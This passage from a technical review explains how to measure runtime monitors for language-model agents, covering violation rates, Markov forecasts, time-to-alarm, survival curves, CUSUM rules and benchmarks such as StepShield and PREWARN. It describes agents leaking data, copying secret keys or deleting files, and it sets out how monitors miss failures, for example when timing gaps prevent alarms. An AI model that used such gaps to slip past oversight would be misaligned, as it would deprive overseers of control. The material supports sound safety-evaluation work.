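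where *X*ₜ is the state at time *t* and *l* is the largest expected change that the designer allows. If *f* is the distance to a target and *l* is negative, the system must get closer on average by at least a set amount per step.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, use the example of a robot that climbs a hill in steps of 0.01. It normally slips backwards a quarter of the time, so its distance to the target falls by an average of 0.005 per step, the minimum the certificate requires. If the slope is steeper than expected and the robot slips 35% of the time, the average falls to 0.003. This violates the condition, but the robot is still moving toward the target and may well reach it.

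Even a robot that is working properly sometimes slips, so the monitor accumulates evidence over successive observations by betting. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each observation, stakes part of it on the distance falling by less than the certificate requires. While the condition holds, no betting strategy can increase the monitor's wealth on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/*δ* is at most *δ*. With *δ* = 0.05, the monitor raises its alarm when its wealth reaches 20. The probability of a false alarm is then at most 5% over the whole run, however long it lasts. A 5% limit at each step would allow many more false alarms.

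Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on control systems and learned controllers, but not on language-model agents. In a building whose heating had lost 8% of its power, the best version of the monitor took a median of 3,043 observations after the first violation to raise an alarm, and 732 when the loss was 12%. Most agent runs would end long before such an alarm. In another system, a 5% loss of control input violated the condition at every step, yet each version of the monitor detected it in fewer than half of the runs. To use the method on a language-model agent, an evaluator would also need a measure that is known to fall on average whenever the agent is working properly, which is much harder to find than a robot's distance from its target.

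### Counting violations by step and by run

Once a condition is fixed, a violation rate still needs a unit. Take ten runs of 20 steps each, 200 steps in all:

| | Violating steps | Share of steps | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step of one run breaks the condition | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| Two steps in every run break the condition | 20 | 10% | 100% |

A report that gives only a violation rate of 10% does not distinguish an agent that usually behaves well but once behaved very badly from an agent that has at least one violation in every run.

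The share of runs with a violation also depends on run length. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a violation, about 18% of 20-step runs will contain at least one, and about 63% of 100-step runs will. An agent can therefore appear less safe by this measure just because its tasks got longer.

The violation rate also depends on how long a violation is taken to last. Suppose an agent leaks a file at step 5 of a 20-step run. Counting only the act of leaking gives a rate of 1 step in 20, or 5%, while counting every step from the leak onward gives 16 in 20, or 80%. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses the second convention because an agent can't take back a leak. For irreversible harms, the share of runs with at least one violation is probably the most useful figure, since it doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards.

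### Forecasting a violation

An alarm that fires when a violation happens is too late to prevent it, so a monitor can instead estimate how likely a violation is within the next few steps. Monitors usually do this with a Markov chain, a model with a fixed set of states where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. "Violated" is an absorbing state, so a run that enters it never leaves.

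In the simplest case, the agent has a 20% chance of a violation at every step and its state does not otherwise change. The chance of completing five steps without a violation is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the chance of a violation within five steps is about 67%. A monitor that raises an alarm when this five-step chance exceeds 50% would do so now, although the chance of a violation at the next step is only 20%.

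Dhodapkar and Pishori's model has five states: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Fixed rules determine the state from the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Reading sensitive data puts an otherwise inactive agent in the mild state. If the agent also takes an irreversible network action, such as sending an email, it enters the violated state.

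The transition probabilities come from 285 recorded runs. A run in the mild state stays there with probability 0.74, moves to elevated with probability 0.13, and goes straight to violated with probability 0.13. Its chance of a violation within two steps is about 24%, the sum of 0.13 (violated on the first step), 0.74 × 0.13 (mild, then violated) and 0.13 × 0.07 (elevated, then violated). Within five steps, the chance is 46%.

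The chance of a violation within five steps is 29.5% from the critical state, lower than the 46.3% from the mild state. This odd result comes from pooling different kinds of task. Mild states were common in communication tasks, which all ended in a violation, while critical states also occurred in technical tasks, which rarely did. The monitor therefore uses a separate chain for each of four task categories. In communication tasks, the five-step chance is 85.1% from the mild state and 96.9% from the elevated state. In system administration and debugging, it stays below 5% from every state. Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a point of no return when its chance of leading to a violation is above 85%. The term refers here to a future violation, not to the loss of any realistic chance of success.

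On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violating runs (94.7%) and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe ones (11.8%). It gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. The 95% confidence intervals are 83% to 99% for detection and 5% to 27% for false alarms, so a user could face false alarms at more than twice the reported rate.

A rule based only on task category does about as well as the monitor. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 technical runs. Raising an alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling run would catch 180 of the 186 runs with violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). These figures cover all 357 runs, not just the test runs, but they are close enough to the monitor's to suggest that most of its success came from knowing the task category. To show that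 watching the agent helps, the study would need to report detection and false alarm rates within each category.

The labels contribute to this pattern because the rules record which tool the agent used but not what it sent. An agent that removed every personal detail before emailing a summary would still get the label "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. Their finding that every agent eventually commits a violation also needs to be read with care, because it is mathematically certain, given unlimited steps, in a chain where risk never falls and every state has some route to "violated". The recorded runs lasted at most 25 steps.

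### Violation rates beside task completion

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) also uses a Markov chain, but its monitor acts on the forecasts. It intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe drops below a threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and did household tasks in a simulator. An unsafe event might be leaving the kitchen for too long with the stove on. The monitor either halted the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt and let the run continue.

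| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn and continue | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

A violation rate under monitoring means little without the completion rate beside it. The strictest halting rule reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the last column shows that the agent completed about one task in ten, down from six in ten. At least 87% of runs ended neither unsafe nor complete. If a monitor halted every run at its first step, the violation rate would be zero, but the agent would complete no tasks.

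Warning the agent gave a better balance, reducing unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while keeping 80.4% of the baseline's completed tasks. It did better on both measures than halting at a threshold of 0.5. These results come from one older model in one simulator, with each chain learned from only 30 runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee for the household chains would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

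Warning times also need a false-alarm rate measured at the same threshold. Wang and colleagues also tested the method on driving software that uses no language model, and report warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a collision or traffic violation. At the threshold that produced that figure, the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the threshold with no false alarms, the longest warning was 15.84 seconds.

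Under some definitions of safety, inaction counts as success. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) study deployed classifiers, not agents. Their safety condition holds if an upper bound on the model's current error is below a limit, or if the model has stopped predicting and handed over to a fallback. A classifier that always abstained would always satisfy this condition, so they report the cost of interventions along with the violations.

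Task completion under a monitor that intervenes has to be measured on new runs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied its rules to 6,680 recorded runs of attacked agents. The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks and missed 577, or 8.6% of all attacked runs. The paper cautions that 8.6% is not the attack success rate to expect with the monitor switched on. An agent whose action is blocked will try something else, which might be safe, useless or another violation, and the recordings don't include that next action.

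## Measuring time-to-alarm

Once an evaluator has labelled the failures or violations in a set of runs, four measurements describe how early a monitor's alarms come. In the formulas below, *T* is the step of the first alarm in a run and *o* is the onset. The symbol *v* stands for any later event the evaluator names, such as a violation, the point of no return or the end of the run.

| Measurement | Formula | Labels needed |
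|---|---|---|
| Time-to-alarm | *T* | Which runs failed |
| Detection delay | *T*⁺ − *o*, where *T*⁺ is the first alarm at or after *o* | Which runs failed, and the onset in each |
| Lead time | *v* − *T* | Which runs failed, and the step of event *v* |
| Early-warning rate | Share of detected failing runs with *T* < *o* | Which runs failed, and the onset in each |

The alarm at step 10 of run B has a time-to-alarm of 10 steps, a detection delay of 2 steps from the first repeat, and a lead time of 2 steps before the point of no return.

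Time-to-alarm needs the fewest labels, but it depends on both when the failure began and how quickly the monitor detected it. An alarm at step 40 is very fast if the failure began at step 39. Detection delay counts from the start of the failure, so it measures only the monitor's speed, but it requires an onset label for every failing run.

These formulas do not specify how to score an alarm that comes before the onset. Suppose a failure begins at step 8 and the monitor fires at steps 4 and 10. The alarm at step 10 gives a detection delay of 2 steps, but it never happens if the alarm at step 4 stops the run. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) found that some evaluations of monitors for harmful or false text treat an early alarm like one that comes promptly after the onset, some give it no credit, and at least one counts it as a miss. The same monitor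 can therefore look excellent or useless depending on the convention, so an evaluator should state which one they used and preferably report premature alarms separately.

### Averages that leave out missed failures

Two monitors watch the same five failing runs, each 20 steps long. The table gives the step of the first alarm.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean over detected runs | Mean with misses counted as 20 |
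|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 3 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Monitor B | 5 | 6 | none | none | none | 5.5 | 14.2 |

Monitor A is earlier on every run, yet its mean over detected runs is almost twice as long as B's because the two means cover different runs. B detects only the two failures that are visible early, while A's mean also includes three that are harder to catch. Kumar and colleagues' median warning time shrank at lower thresholds for the same reason.

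An evaluator can compare only the runs that both monitors detect. On runs 1 and 2, A averages 3.5 steps and B averages 5.5, which ranks them correctly but ignores A's three extra detections. The evaluator can instead keep all five runs by counting each miss as 20 steps, which assumes that someone discovers the failure when the run ends. But if the runs had a limit of 100 steps and each miss counted as 100, B's mean would rise to 62.2 without any change in its alarms. The median is less sensitive to this choice. A's median is 10 steps, and B has no median because it raises an alarm in fewer than half of the runs.

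### Censoring and survival curves

A survival curve plots *S*(*t*), the share of failing runs that still have no alarm after step *t*, so there is no need to pick a single number. For monitor A, the curve drops to 0.8 at step 3, 0.6 at step 4, 0.4 at step 10, 0.2 at step 14 and 0 at step 19. For monitor B, it drops to 0.8 at step 5 and 0.6 at step 6, then stays there. The final height is the share of failures missed, and the area under the curve up to step 20 is the mean time-to-alarm with each miss counted as 20.

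Some runs stop before the evaluator can learn when the alarm would have come, perhaps because a server crashed. Statisticians call such a run right-censored. Its alarm time is unknown, but it is known to be later than the last step observed. To use that information, the evaluator first calculates the hazard *h*(*t*), the number of first alarms at step *t* divided by the number of runs that reached step *t* without an alarm. The curve is then

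*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

Suppose a crash ends run 3 at step 8, two steps before monitor A would have fired. The curve is 0.6 after step 4, as before. Only two runs are still in progress at step 14, and the monitor fires on one of them, so the hazard is 1/2 and the curve falls to 0.3. It reaches 0 at step 19. Dropping run 3 would have put the curve at 0.5 after step 4, making the monitor look faster than it was. Counting run 3 as a miss would have kept the curve from falling below 0.2.

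This calculation assumes that the interrupted runs resemble the ones that continue. It should not be used for runs that the agent ends itself. If an agent finishes a failed run at step 14 and no alarm has fired, the monitor has missed the failure. Treating that run as censored would count a possible later alarm in the monitor's favor, even though the run had already ended.

Survival analysis can also describe the time until the failure itself. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies it to conversations with nine language models, none working as an agent. Each model first answered a question correctly and then received up to eight follow-up messages designed to talk it out of the answer. The first turn with a wrong answer counted as the failure. Conversations with no wrong answer in eight turns are censored, since a ninth message might have produced one.

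Their monitor estimates the chance of a failure within the next two turns, given none so far:

risk = 1 − *S*(*t* + 2) / *S*(*t*),

where *S* is now the chance of remaining correct. The monitor raises an alert when the risk exceeds a threshold tuned on training conversations.

Of 140 test conversations, 88 failed, and the monitor gave a warning before the failure in 76% of those. The median lead time was two turns and the mean was 2.3. The monitor also raised an alert in 19% of the 52 conversations that stayed correct. A simpler monitor, which fired when the topic shifted sharply, gave a warning before 62% of the failures and raised an alert in 32% of the correct conversations.

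The lead times leave out the 24% of failures with no warning. If those count as zero turns, the mean drops from 2.3 to about 1.7. The 19% false-alarm rate is uncertain because "safe" means only that the model did not fail within eight turns. Some of those alerts may have correctly anticipated a failure at turn 9 or 10. A live version would also have to calculate its inputs from only the turns so far. One input, the total change of topic over a conversation, grows with every turn, so calculating it after the conversation ends would reveal how long the conversation lasted.

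### StepShield's early intervention rate

Most agent benchmarks score a monitor on whole runs. *StepShield* (Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues, 2026) instead scores it mainly on timing, using code agents that break rules, for example by copying secret keys or deleting files outside their task.

Language models wrote the runs, so they are accounts of agent behaviour rather than recordings of agents using tools. The prompt specified a task, a length between 3 and 20 steps and, for a rogue run, a violation and the step at which to commit it. A second prompt produced a clean run for the same task. The violations came from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns, which the researchers based mainly on agents they had seen misbehave at work. As with the injected faults in AFTraj-2K, the evaluator knows when each violation begins, but the violations may be unusually easy to spot.

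The definition of the early intervention rate changed between versions of the paper. The first version defined it as the share of all rogue runs with an alarm at or before the first violating step, so a monitor that fired at step 1 of every run would score 1.0. In the revised version, an alarm counts as early if it comes within three steps after the violation begins, and the rate covers only the rogue runs that the monitor detects. Excluding undetected runs repeats the problem with monitor B, so the revised version also multiplies the rate by the detection rate to get the share of all rogue runs caught in time.

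The best-known result is a rate of 0.59 for a language-model judge against 0.26 for a program that matches suspicious text patterns. Both versions report these figures but define the rate differently, so at least one description is probably wrong. Under the first definition, the judge caught 59% of all rogue runs in time. Under the second, the 59% applies only to the 62% of rogue runs that the judge detected, so it caught about 37% of all rogue runs in time. The judge also raised false alarms on 36.4% of clean runs, against 18.6% for the pattern matcher, so part of its advantage could come from firing more often.

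The revised paper now uses 0.59 and 0.26 only for side experiments, on runs built from the same templates that the researchers had used to develop the pattern matcher. Its main test uses 216 runs from new templates:

| | Early intervention rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.89 | 5.6% |
| Pattern matcher | 0.23 | 77.8% |
| Random timing | 0.24 | – |

The judge detected 95% of the rogue runs and caught about 85% of them in time. The pattern matcher's timing was no better than chance. The judge also raised far fewer false alarms, which makes this much stronger evidence that the judge detects failures earlier. Chance does fairly well because the runs are so short that a three-step window covers a good part of many runs. In the side experiments, the judge's rate fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20.

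The first version also estimated that early detection would save companies $108 million over five years. It assumed 100 million runs in the first year, growing 35% a year. It also assumed that a combined detector, which applies cheap rules first and calls the judge only when they are inconclusive, would cut the cost of a run from $0.10 to $0.025. Those assumptions give savings of only about $75 million. The $0.025 is also doubtful, because the combined detector saved only 24.9% of tokens. By the paper's own cost formula, a run would still cost about $0.078.

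The revised version's lowest estimate is a saving of $74 million, based on 91 million monitored steps a day. The saving comes from calling the judge on about a quarter of the steps instead of all of them. It doesn't include any savings from stopping runs early, so it doesn't measure the value of an earlier alarm.

### PREWARN and the random-alarm reference

De Negri and colleagues propose PREWARN, a protocol that applies to any failure with a labelled onset. They tested it on repetition loops in single responses from three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, not on agent runs, and measured time in tokens. A response failed if it began to repeat itself and continued until the 4,096-token limit.

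The protocol has three steps:

1. **Fix the threshold on validation data.** The user chooses a false-alarm budget, for example 5% of healthy responses. The threshold is the lowest value that keeps the monitor within that budget on the validation data, and it does not change afterwards.
2. **Run the monitor on test data.** The monitor scores each token using only what is available at that point, and the evaluator records the first alarm in each response.
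3. **Score the alarms against the onset.** The evaluator reports the detection rate, the early-warning rate and the median of *T* − *o* over detected failures. The paper calls this median the lead, but it has the opposite sign from the lead time defined above, so a negative value means a warning before the onset.

The early-warning rate should be compared with chance, because some alarms precede the onset by luck. PREWARN compares each monitor with random alarms that fire at every token with the same small probability, chosen to match the monitor's false-alarm budget. If the alarms instead fire per step, in agent runs of 20 steps with a budget of 5%, that probability is about 0.26%. About 70% of the random alarms on failing runs will then come before the onset if failures begin at step 15, but only about 10% will if failures begin at step 3. An early-warning rate of 60% would be worse than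 chance in the first case and far better in the second.

The results for one of the models, Apertus, were as follows, with a 5% budget and 116 failing responses:

| Monitor | AUROC | Detection rate | Early-warning rate | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.890 | 32% | 25% | 985 tokens after onset |
| Fires only at the token limit | 0.999 | 100% | 0% | 3,276 after |
| Measures repeated text | 0.998 | 100% | 27% | 230 after |
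| Frozen probe | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 172 before |
| Adapted probe | 0.999 | 100% | 70% | 214 before |

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The frozen probe reads them as they are, while the adapted probe reads them from a modified copy of the model's layers, which requires extra computation. Every method except random alarms has an AUROC of at least 0.998, even a rule that can't give any warning because it fires only at the token limit. AUROC doesn't measure how early an alarm fires because it uses only the highest score in each response, which usually comes deep inside the loop. Even random alarms reach 0.890, since failing responses are much longer than healthy ones and so contain more chances for an alarm.

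Probes with nearly the same AUROC also differ in how often and how early they flag tokens. In the 256 tokens before the onset, the adapted probe flagged 52% of tokens and the frozen probe 19%. Before that window, the adapted probe flagged 35% and the frozen probe 6%. Their early-warning rates are close, so much of the adapted probe's extra flagging is on responses that the frozen probe had already flagged, and many of the extra flags come long before the loop. Choosing among frozen probes by AUROC can also mean picking one that warns less often. One training method gave an AUROC of 0.9998 and an early-warning rate of 58%, while another gave 0.9989 and 67%.

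The results depend on the model. On Llama, the frozen probe fired before onset in 59% of the loops it detected, compared with 34% for random alarms. On Mistral, it did so in only 26%, compared with 17% for random alarms, and its median alarm came 108 tokens after onset. On prompts from sources not used in training, the frozen probes still detected almost every loop, but fired before onset in only 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral.

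PREWARN defines onset as the first token of the first pass through the loop, before any text has repeated. A monitor that counts repeats can generally fire before then only on unrelated repetition. By this definition, the loop in run B would begin with the first search at step 7, and the alarm at step 10 would be three steps late instead of two. Loops also have an unusually clear onset. If an agent slowly settles on a wrong diagnosis, the onset is harder to label, and the early-warning rate would be as uncertain as that label.

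Late predictions are known to inflate the scores of medical models. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues of a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 over those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly below chance, over those made before doctors had begun to test or treat for sepsis. The model's predictions had probably relied on signs that doctors already suspected it.

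Evaluators should include an alarm that fires at a fixed step as a reference alongside random alarms. *RESCUE* tested such a decoy for robot policies, which fired without using any information about the robot. The study's timeliness score is the share of detected failures in which the alarm comes while recovery is still possible, and the decoy met the standard for this score in three of four test settings. A fixed-step alarm can also avoid false alarms because successful runs tend to finish before it fires.

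### Steps, tokens, seconds and share of run length

All of these measurements need a clock, and the choice can change the result.

| Clock | Good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Counting the opportunities to intervene | One step may take a second or ten minutes |
| Tokens | Estimating the model's computing cost | Leaves out time spent waiting for tools |
| Seconds | Judging whether a person can respond | Changes with the model, hardware and tools |
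| Share of run length | Comparing finished runs of different lengths | Unknown while the run is in progress |

The alarm in run B comes two steps before the point of no return. If each step takes 1.5 seconds, a person has only three seconds to respond, which is too short to be useful. If each step runs a test suite for a minute, the person has two minutes, which might be enough. An automatic stop could work in both cases, so measuring lead time in steps is enough for automatic stops but not for a monitor that calls a person.

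A monitor's alarm threshold can also depend on the clock. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), which monitors robot policies, sets a separate threshold for each timestep from the scores of successful runs at that timestep. A robot that acts at a fixed rate reaches timestep 10 after the same number of seconds in every run, but a language-model agent's steps vary in duration, so a monitor that works well with one clock may fail with another.

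*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) corrects an earlier study by Modgil, in which a monitor added up signs of trouble in a coding agent's actions into a "frustration" score. The score was supposed to fade with a half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor alarmed almost constantly, and Modgil concluded at the time that trouble built up faster than it faded. An audit later found that the software had passed the monitor a gap of zero seconds between actions, so the score had never faded.

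Modgil then replayed 20 recorded coding runs with different gaps between actions, changing nothing else:

| Seconds between actions | Runs with any alarm | Runs with a near-constant alarm | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An alarm is near-constant if the score stayed above the threshold for at least 90% of the actions after first crossing it. The agent took the same actions in every row.

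A simpler monitor from the same study shows the cause clearly. Each error adds 0.15 to its score, the score halves every 150 seconds, and the alarm fires at 0.7. With 1.5 seconds between actions, the score barely decays, so five errors in a row trigger the alarm. With 60 seconds between actions, the score loses about 24% during each gap. Even if every action fails, it never rises above about 0.62, so the alarm cannot fire. A third monitor, which updated its score once per action regardless of elapsed time, raised identical alarms at every gap length.

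Modgil timed five debugging runs by a small, fast model and found a median gap of 1.53 seconds, well inside the constant-alarm range. He extended this result to autonomous coding in general in the first version of the paper, but withdrew that claim in the corrected version because a companion study found longer gaps with larger models in a production system. In that study's shorter sessions, the monitor had too little evidence to reach its maximum score. The timing problem exists regardless of the measured gap. A company that switched to a slower model, or made a person approve each action, could stop such a monitor from firing without noticing.

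Time-to-alarm uses only the first alarm in each run, so it would not reveal the constant alarms. An evaluator who records every alarm with its step and timestamp can spot them and also convert results between steps and elapsed time. Modgil also tried a version that fires only when the score crosses the threshold and cannot fire again until the score has dropped well below it. This version fired at most three times per run, but its alarms still did not match the points where human annotators would have intervened.

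Share of run length is *T* / *L*, where *L* is the total number of steps. *Automata from Agent Traces* uses it for its coding-agent monitor, whose alarms came 32% of the way through a run on average. This share is easy to compare across runs of different lengths, but it depends on when the agent stops, as does the lead time to the end of a run. The alarm in run B comes 71% of the way through but would have come at 63% if the agent had continued to its limit of 16 steps.

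A monitor cannot use this share as an input, or fire "a third of the way through", because the steps so far do not determine *L*. At step 10 of run B, the agent might stop at step 11 or continue to step 16. The share is also uninformative when an alarm stops the run, because the alarm is then at the last step and the share is always 100%. The share of the step limit has neither problem, because the limit is fixed in advance. In run B, the alarm at step 10 comes after 63% of the 16 allowed steps, whatever the agent does next.

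## Choosing what the monitor reads and how it accumulates evidence

How early a monitor can raise an alarm depends on what it reads at each step and how it combines that with what it read earlier. The main signals differ in the access and compute they need and in the failures they miss.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action records and tool results | The run's log | Often under a millisecond per step | Wrong results that follow normal-looking behaviour |
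| Stated confidence | A change to the agent's prompt, or an extra model call | A few tokens or one call per step | Mistakes the agent is confident about |
| Token probabilities | A provider that returns them | Almost nothing | Fluent mistakes, where every word was likely |
| Internal activations | The model's weights, or a server that exposes the activations | A small classifier per step | Failures unlike those in its training runs |
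| Second model as judge | The run's log | One model call per check | Varies with the judge |
| Exact checks | The log, and a rule that every correct run satisfies | Almost nothing | Anything the rule does not cover |

### What each signal misses

Almost every agent's log contains its actions and tool results, which a program can score quickly. *Automata from Agent Traces* builds a map of the states an agent passes through, then flags runs that cycle too much or stay in one state for at least five steps. Replaying a run on the map takes 0.006 milliseconds. But the map was too coarse to separate different kinds of failure on retail customer-service runs and one collection of coding runs, and the monitor raised too many alarms on them.

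Monitors of this kind cannot detect a failure that leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. With a 10% false-alarm budget, Kumar and colleagues detected 61% of failures on desktop tasks involving several applications, where agents tended to struggle for a long time. They detected 22% on browser tasks and none on media-player or document tasks, where the agent usually finished quickly. In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan that assumed the wrong formatting, which would have scored 0.29. The same agent scored 0.99 with the right content, and its behaviour did not reveal the difference.

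Token probabilities have added little in these tests. Kumar and colleagues found that token probabilities predicted failure only to the extent that they reflected run length. Dubey removed them from a monitor tested on four collections of runs, and the monitor's AUROC did not change. Monitoring may therefore lose little when a provider withholds token probabilities.

Activations are harder to obtain but can be much more informative. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained a small classifier for each of the first six rounds of a run, where a round is one action and its result, and stopped runs that seemed likely to fail. One version used the model's activations, and another used only token probabilities, text lengths and the number of earlier error messages. The target for both was to let 95% of the runs that would have succeeded finish. With a small model on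 WebShop, a simulated online shop, the activation version saved 41.6% of generated tokens and the other saved 9.9%. With a different model on TextCraft, a crafting game, the savings were 42.2% and 24.8%. Combining the two kinds of signal gave no further gain. The second version's signals were deliberately simple, so a better monitor of the log might narrow the gap.

A probe that separates two sets of examples well may still be a poor monitor. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* tested three ways of reading a model's internal state to warn of harmful text or actions before the model produced them. Each looked promising at first but failed a check of whether it generalised or was specific to the harmful action. For example, a probe may detect a suspicious prompt without indicating what the model will do next.

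A second model can act as a judge and read the log for meaning, but its error rates have to be measured. Dubey first assumed a judge that detected 90% of failures with a 2% false-alarm rate, but Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 54.8% with a 5.2% false-alarm rate when tested. In a simulation where a lightweight monitor called the judge only on suspicious steps, a judge with the assumed rates kept 82% of the detection achieved by judging every step, while one with the measured rates kept 43%. A newer model would probably do better. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted context. Dubey's monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases, so the two are more useful together than alone.

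### Three alarm rules

Suppose the scores of healthy steps average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The single-score rule from the earlier examples fires at the first score above a fixed threshold. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) instead fires when a safety score falls below the threshold.

A persistence rule flags each step whose score exceeds a lower threshold and raises an alarm only after several flags in a row. This prevents a single odd step from causing an alarm, but one unflagged step resets the count.

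The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up moderately high scores even when none is remarkable on its own:

*W*₀ = 0, and *W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − *k*).

Here *s*ₜ is the score at step *t*, and *k* is an allowance subtracted at every step so that ordinary variation does not build up. The monitor raises an alarm when *W*ₜ exceeds its own threshold. The sum cannot fall below zero. Without that limit, thirty healthy steps averaging zero would take the sum to −15 with *k* = 0.5, which would hide a later failure.

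In the invented run below, a failure begins at step 3 and raises the average score to about 1.4. The single-score rule fires when a score exceeds 2.8, the persistence rule fires after two scores in a row above 1.6, and the CUSUM has *k* = 0.5 and a threshold of 4. If healthy scores are independent and normally distributed, each rule raises a false alarm in roughly 5% of healthy 20-step runs.

| Step | Score | Above 2.8? | Above 1.6? | CUSUM |
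|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | No | No | 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so 0 |
| 2 | −0.7 | No | No | 0 − 0.7 − 0.5 = −1.2, so 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | No | No | 0 + 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.7 | No | Yes | 0.8 + 1.7 − 0.5 = 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | No | No | 2.0 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 2.7 |
| 6 | 1.7 | No | Yes | 2.7 + 1.7 − 0.5 = 3.9 |
| 7 | 1.1 | No | No | 3.9 + 1.1 − 0.5 = 4.5, **alarm** |
| 8 | 1.5 | No | No | 4.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 5.5 |

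No score comes near 2.8, and the two scores above 1.6 are not consecutive, so only the CUSUM raises an alarm, at step 7, four steps after the onset. The sum grows by an average of 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 per shifted score, so it takes about five of them to pass 4. If the run had ended at step 6, the CUSUM would have missed the failure too.

The single-score rule is faster for a large, sudden change. If the score had jumped to 3.5 at step 3 and stayed there, that rule would have fired at once, while the CUSUM would have reached 3 at step 3 and fired at step 4. A shift smaller than *k* does not build up on average, so the CUSUM will usually miss it. A smaller *k* makes the CUSUM more sensitive, but the threshold must then rise to keep false alarms within budget.

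A CUSUM also can't distinguish a harmful lasting change from a harmless one. In the earlier example, the healthy run that kept checking a slow build server would produce a long series of raised scores and probably a false alarm.

A persistence rule, which fires only after several flags in a row, can look better than it is if the threshold for each flag stays the same. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested such rules on a driving model, flagging moments when the model's stated reasoning did not match its planned path. Requiring two flags in a row raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but cut the detection rate from 0.88 to 0.60, and requiring three cut it to 0.44. Raising the threshold on single scores would also have increased precision and lowered the detection rate, so these figures do not show that persistence itself helped. De Negri and colleagues made a fairer comparison on repetition loops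 in single text responses. They required 1, 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row and reset the threshold each time to keep the same false-alarm budget. The longer rules had lower thresholds and flagged more tokens before the loop, but their first alarms came no earlier because they had to wait for the full run of flags.

The choice of signal still matters once the rule is fixed. Kumar and colleagues ran a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 on six signals from their desktop agent, including token count, unexpected screens and phrases such as "not working". They compared it with a CUSUM on token count alone.

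| False-alarm budget | Failures detected, six signals | Failures detected, tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% |

The extra signals did not help at the strictest budget, though the small differences are uncertain with only 71 failures. In the same study, a betting test similar to the one Giacobbe and colleagues used gave earlier alarms but on fewer failures.

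### Dubey's monitor and the time left after onset

Dubey's monitor applies a CUSUM to surprise. It learns from healthy runs only, which means that nobody has to collect or label failures to train it. At each step it does the following:

1. It turns the step's text, uncertainty and action record into 43 to 60 numbers.
2. It predicts these numbers from the earlier steps and measures the prediction error. The predictor is an echo-state network, a network with fixed random connections in which only the final layer is trained. Training takes 1.7 seconds.
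3. It keeps a separate CUSUM of the error for the text, the uncertainty and the action, and uses the largest of the three as its score. A problem in one of them therefore does not get averaged away.
4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set from the highest scores of other healthy runs.

Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, plus a median of 0.7 milliseconds to prepare the numbers.

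The study covers 2,823 runs in 25 collections, with three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its best-known result, 71% detection with a false-alarm budget of 5% and a measured rate of 4.4%, comes from a separate simulation with no language model, in which Dubey wrote the signs of each failure directly into the numbers that the monitor reads. Dubey says that no claim about deployment depends on this result.

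On real agents, at the same false-alarm budget, the monitor detected 57% of failures in a Qwen model's long research runs and 38% in Gemini's runs of the same task. The Gemini runs had a median of four steps left after the failure began, compared with eight for Qwen. Among failures with similar numbers of steps left, the detection rates were close, at 53% for Gemini and 56% for Qwen.

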